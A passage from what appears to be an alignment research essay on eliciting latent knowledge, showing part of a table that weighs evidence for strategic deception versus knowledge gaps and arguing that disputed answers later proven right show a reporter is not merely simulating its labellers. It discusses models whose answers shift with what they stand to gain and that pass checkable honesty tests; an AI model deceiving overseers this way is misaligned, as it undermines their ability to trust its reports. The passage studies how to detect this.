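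| A new instrument or proof checker supplies labels that don't depend on opinion | Knowledge gap | Down, in that subject |
| Developers rely on models for judgments that nobody has time to review | Knowledge gap | Up, in that subject |
| With the evidence fixed, answers change according to what the model stands to gain | Strategic deception | Up |
| A model gets high marks on honesty questions that people can answer | None that separates the two reporters | Almost none |

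The third row specifies that the larger models can predict the mistakes. Otherwise the result would be reassuring only until they learned to.

Some of the best evidence against simulation would come from answers that labellers reject and that later prove correct. If a reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the labellers don't believe it, and an inspection then finds an empty pedestal, the reporter wasn't predicting those labellers. One such case could be luck, so developers would need to record disputed answers. Suppose labellers are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. A reporter that contradicted them at random would be right in only 5% of the disputes. A reporter that was right in most disputes would have to be using information its labellers lacked, though it might still be simulating some better-informed person.
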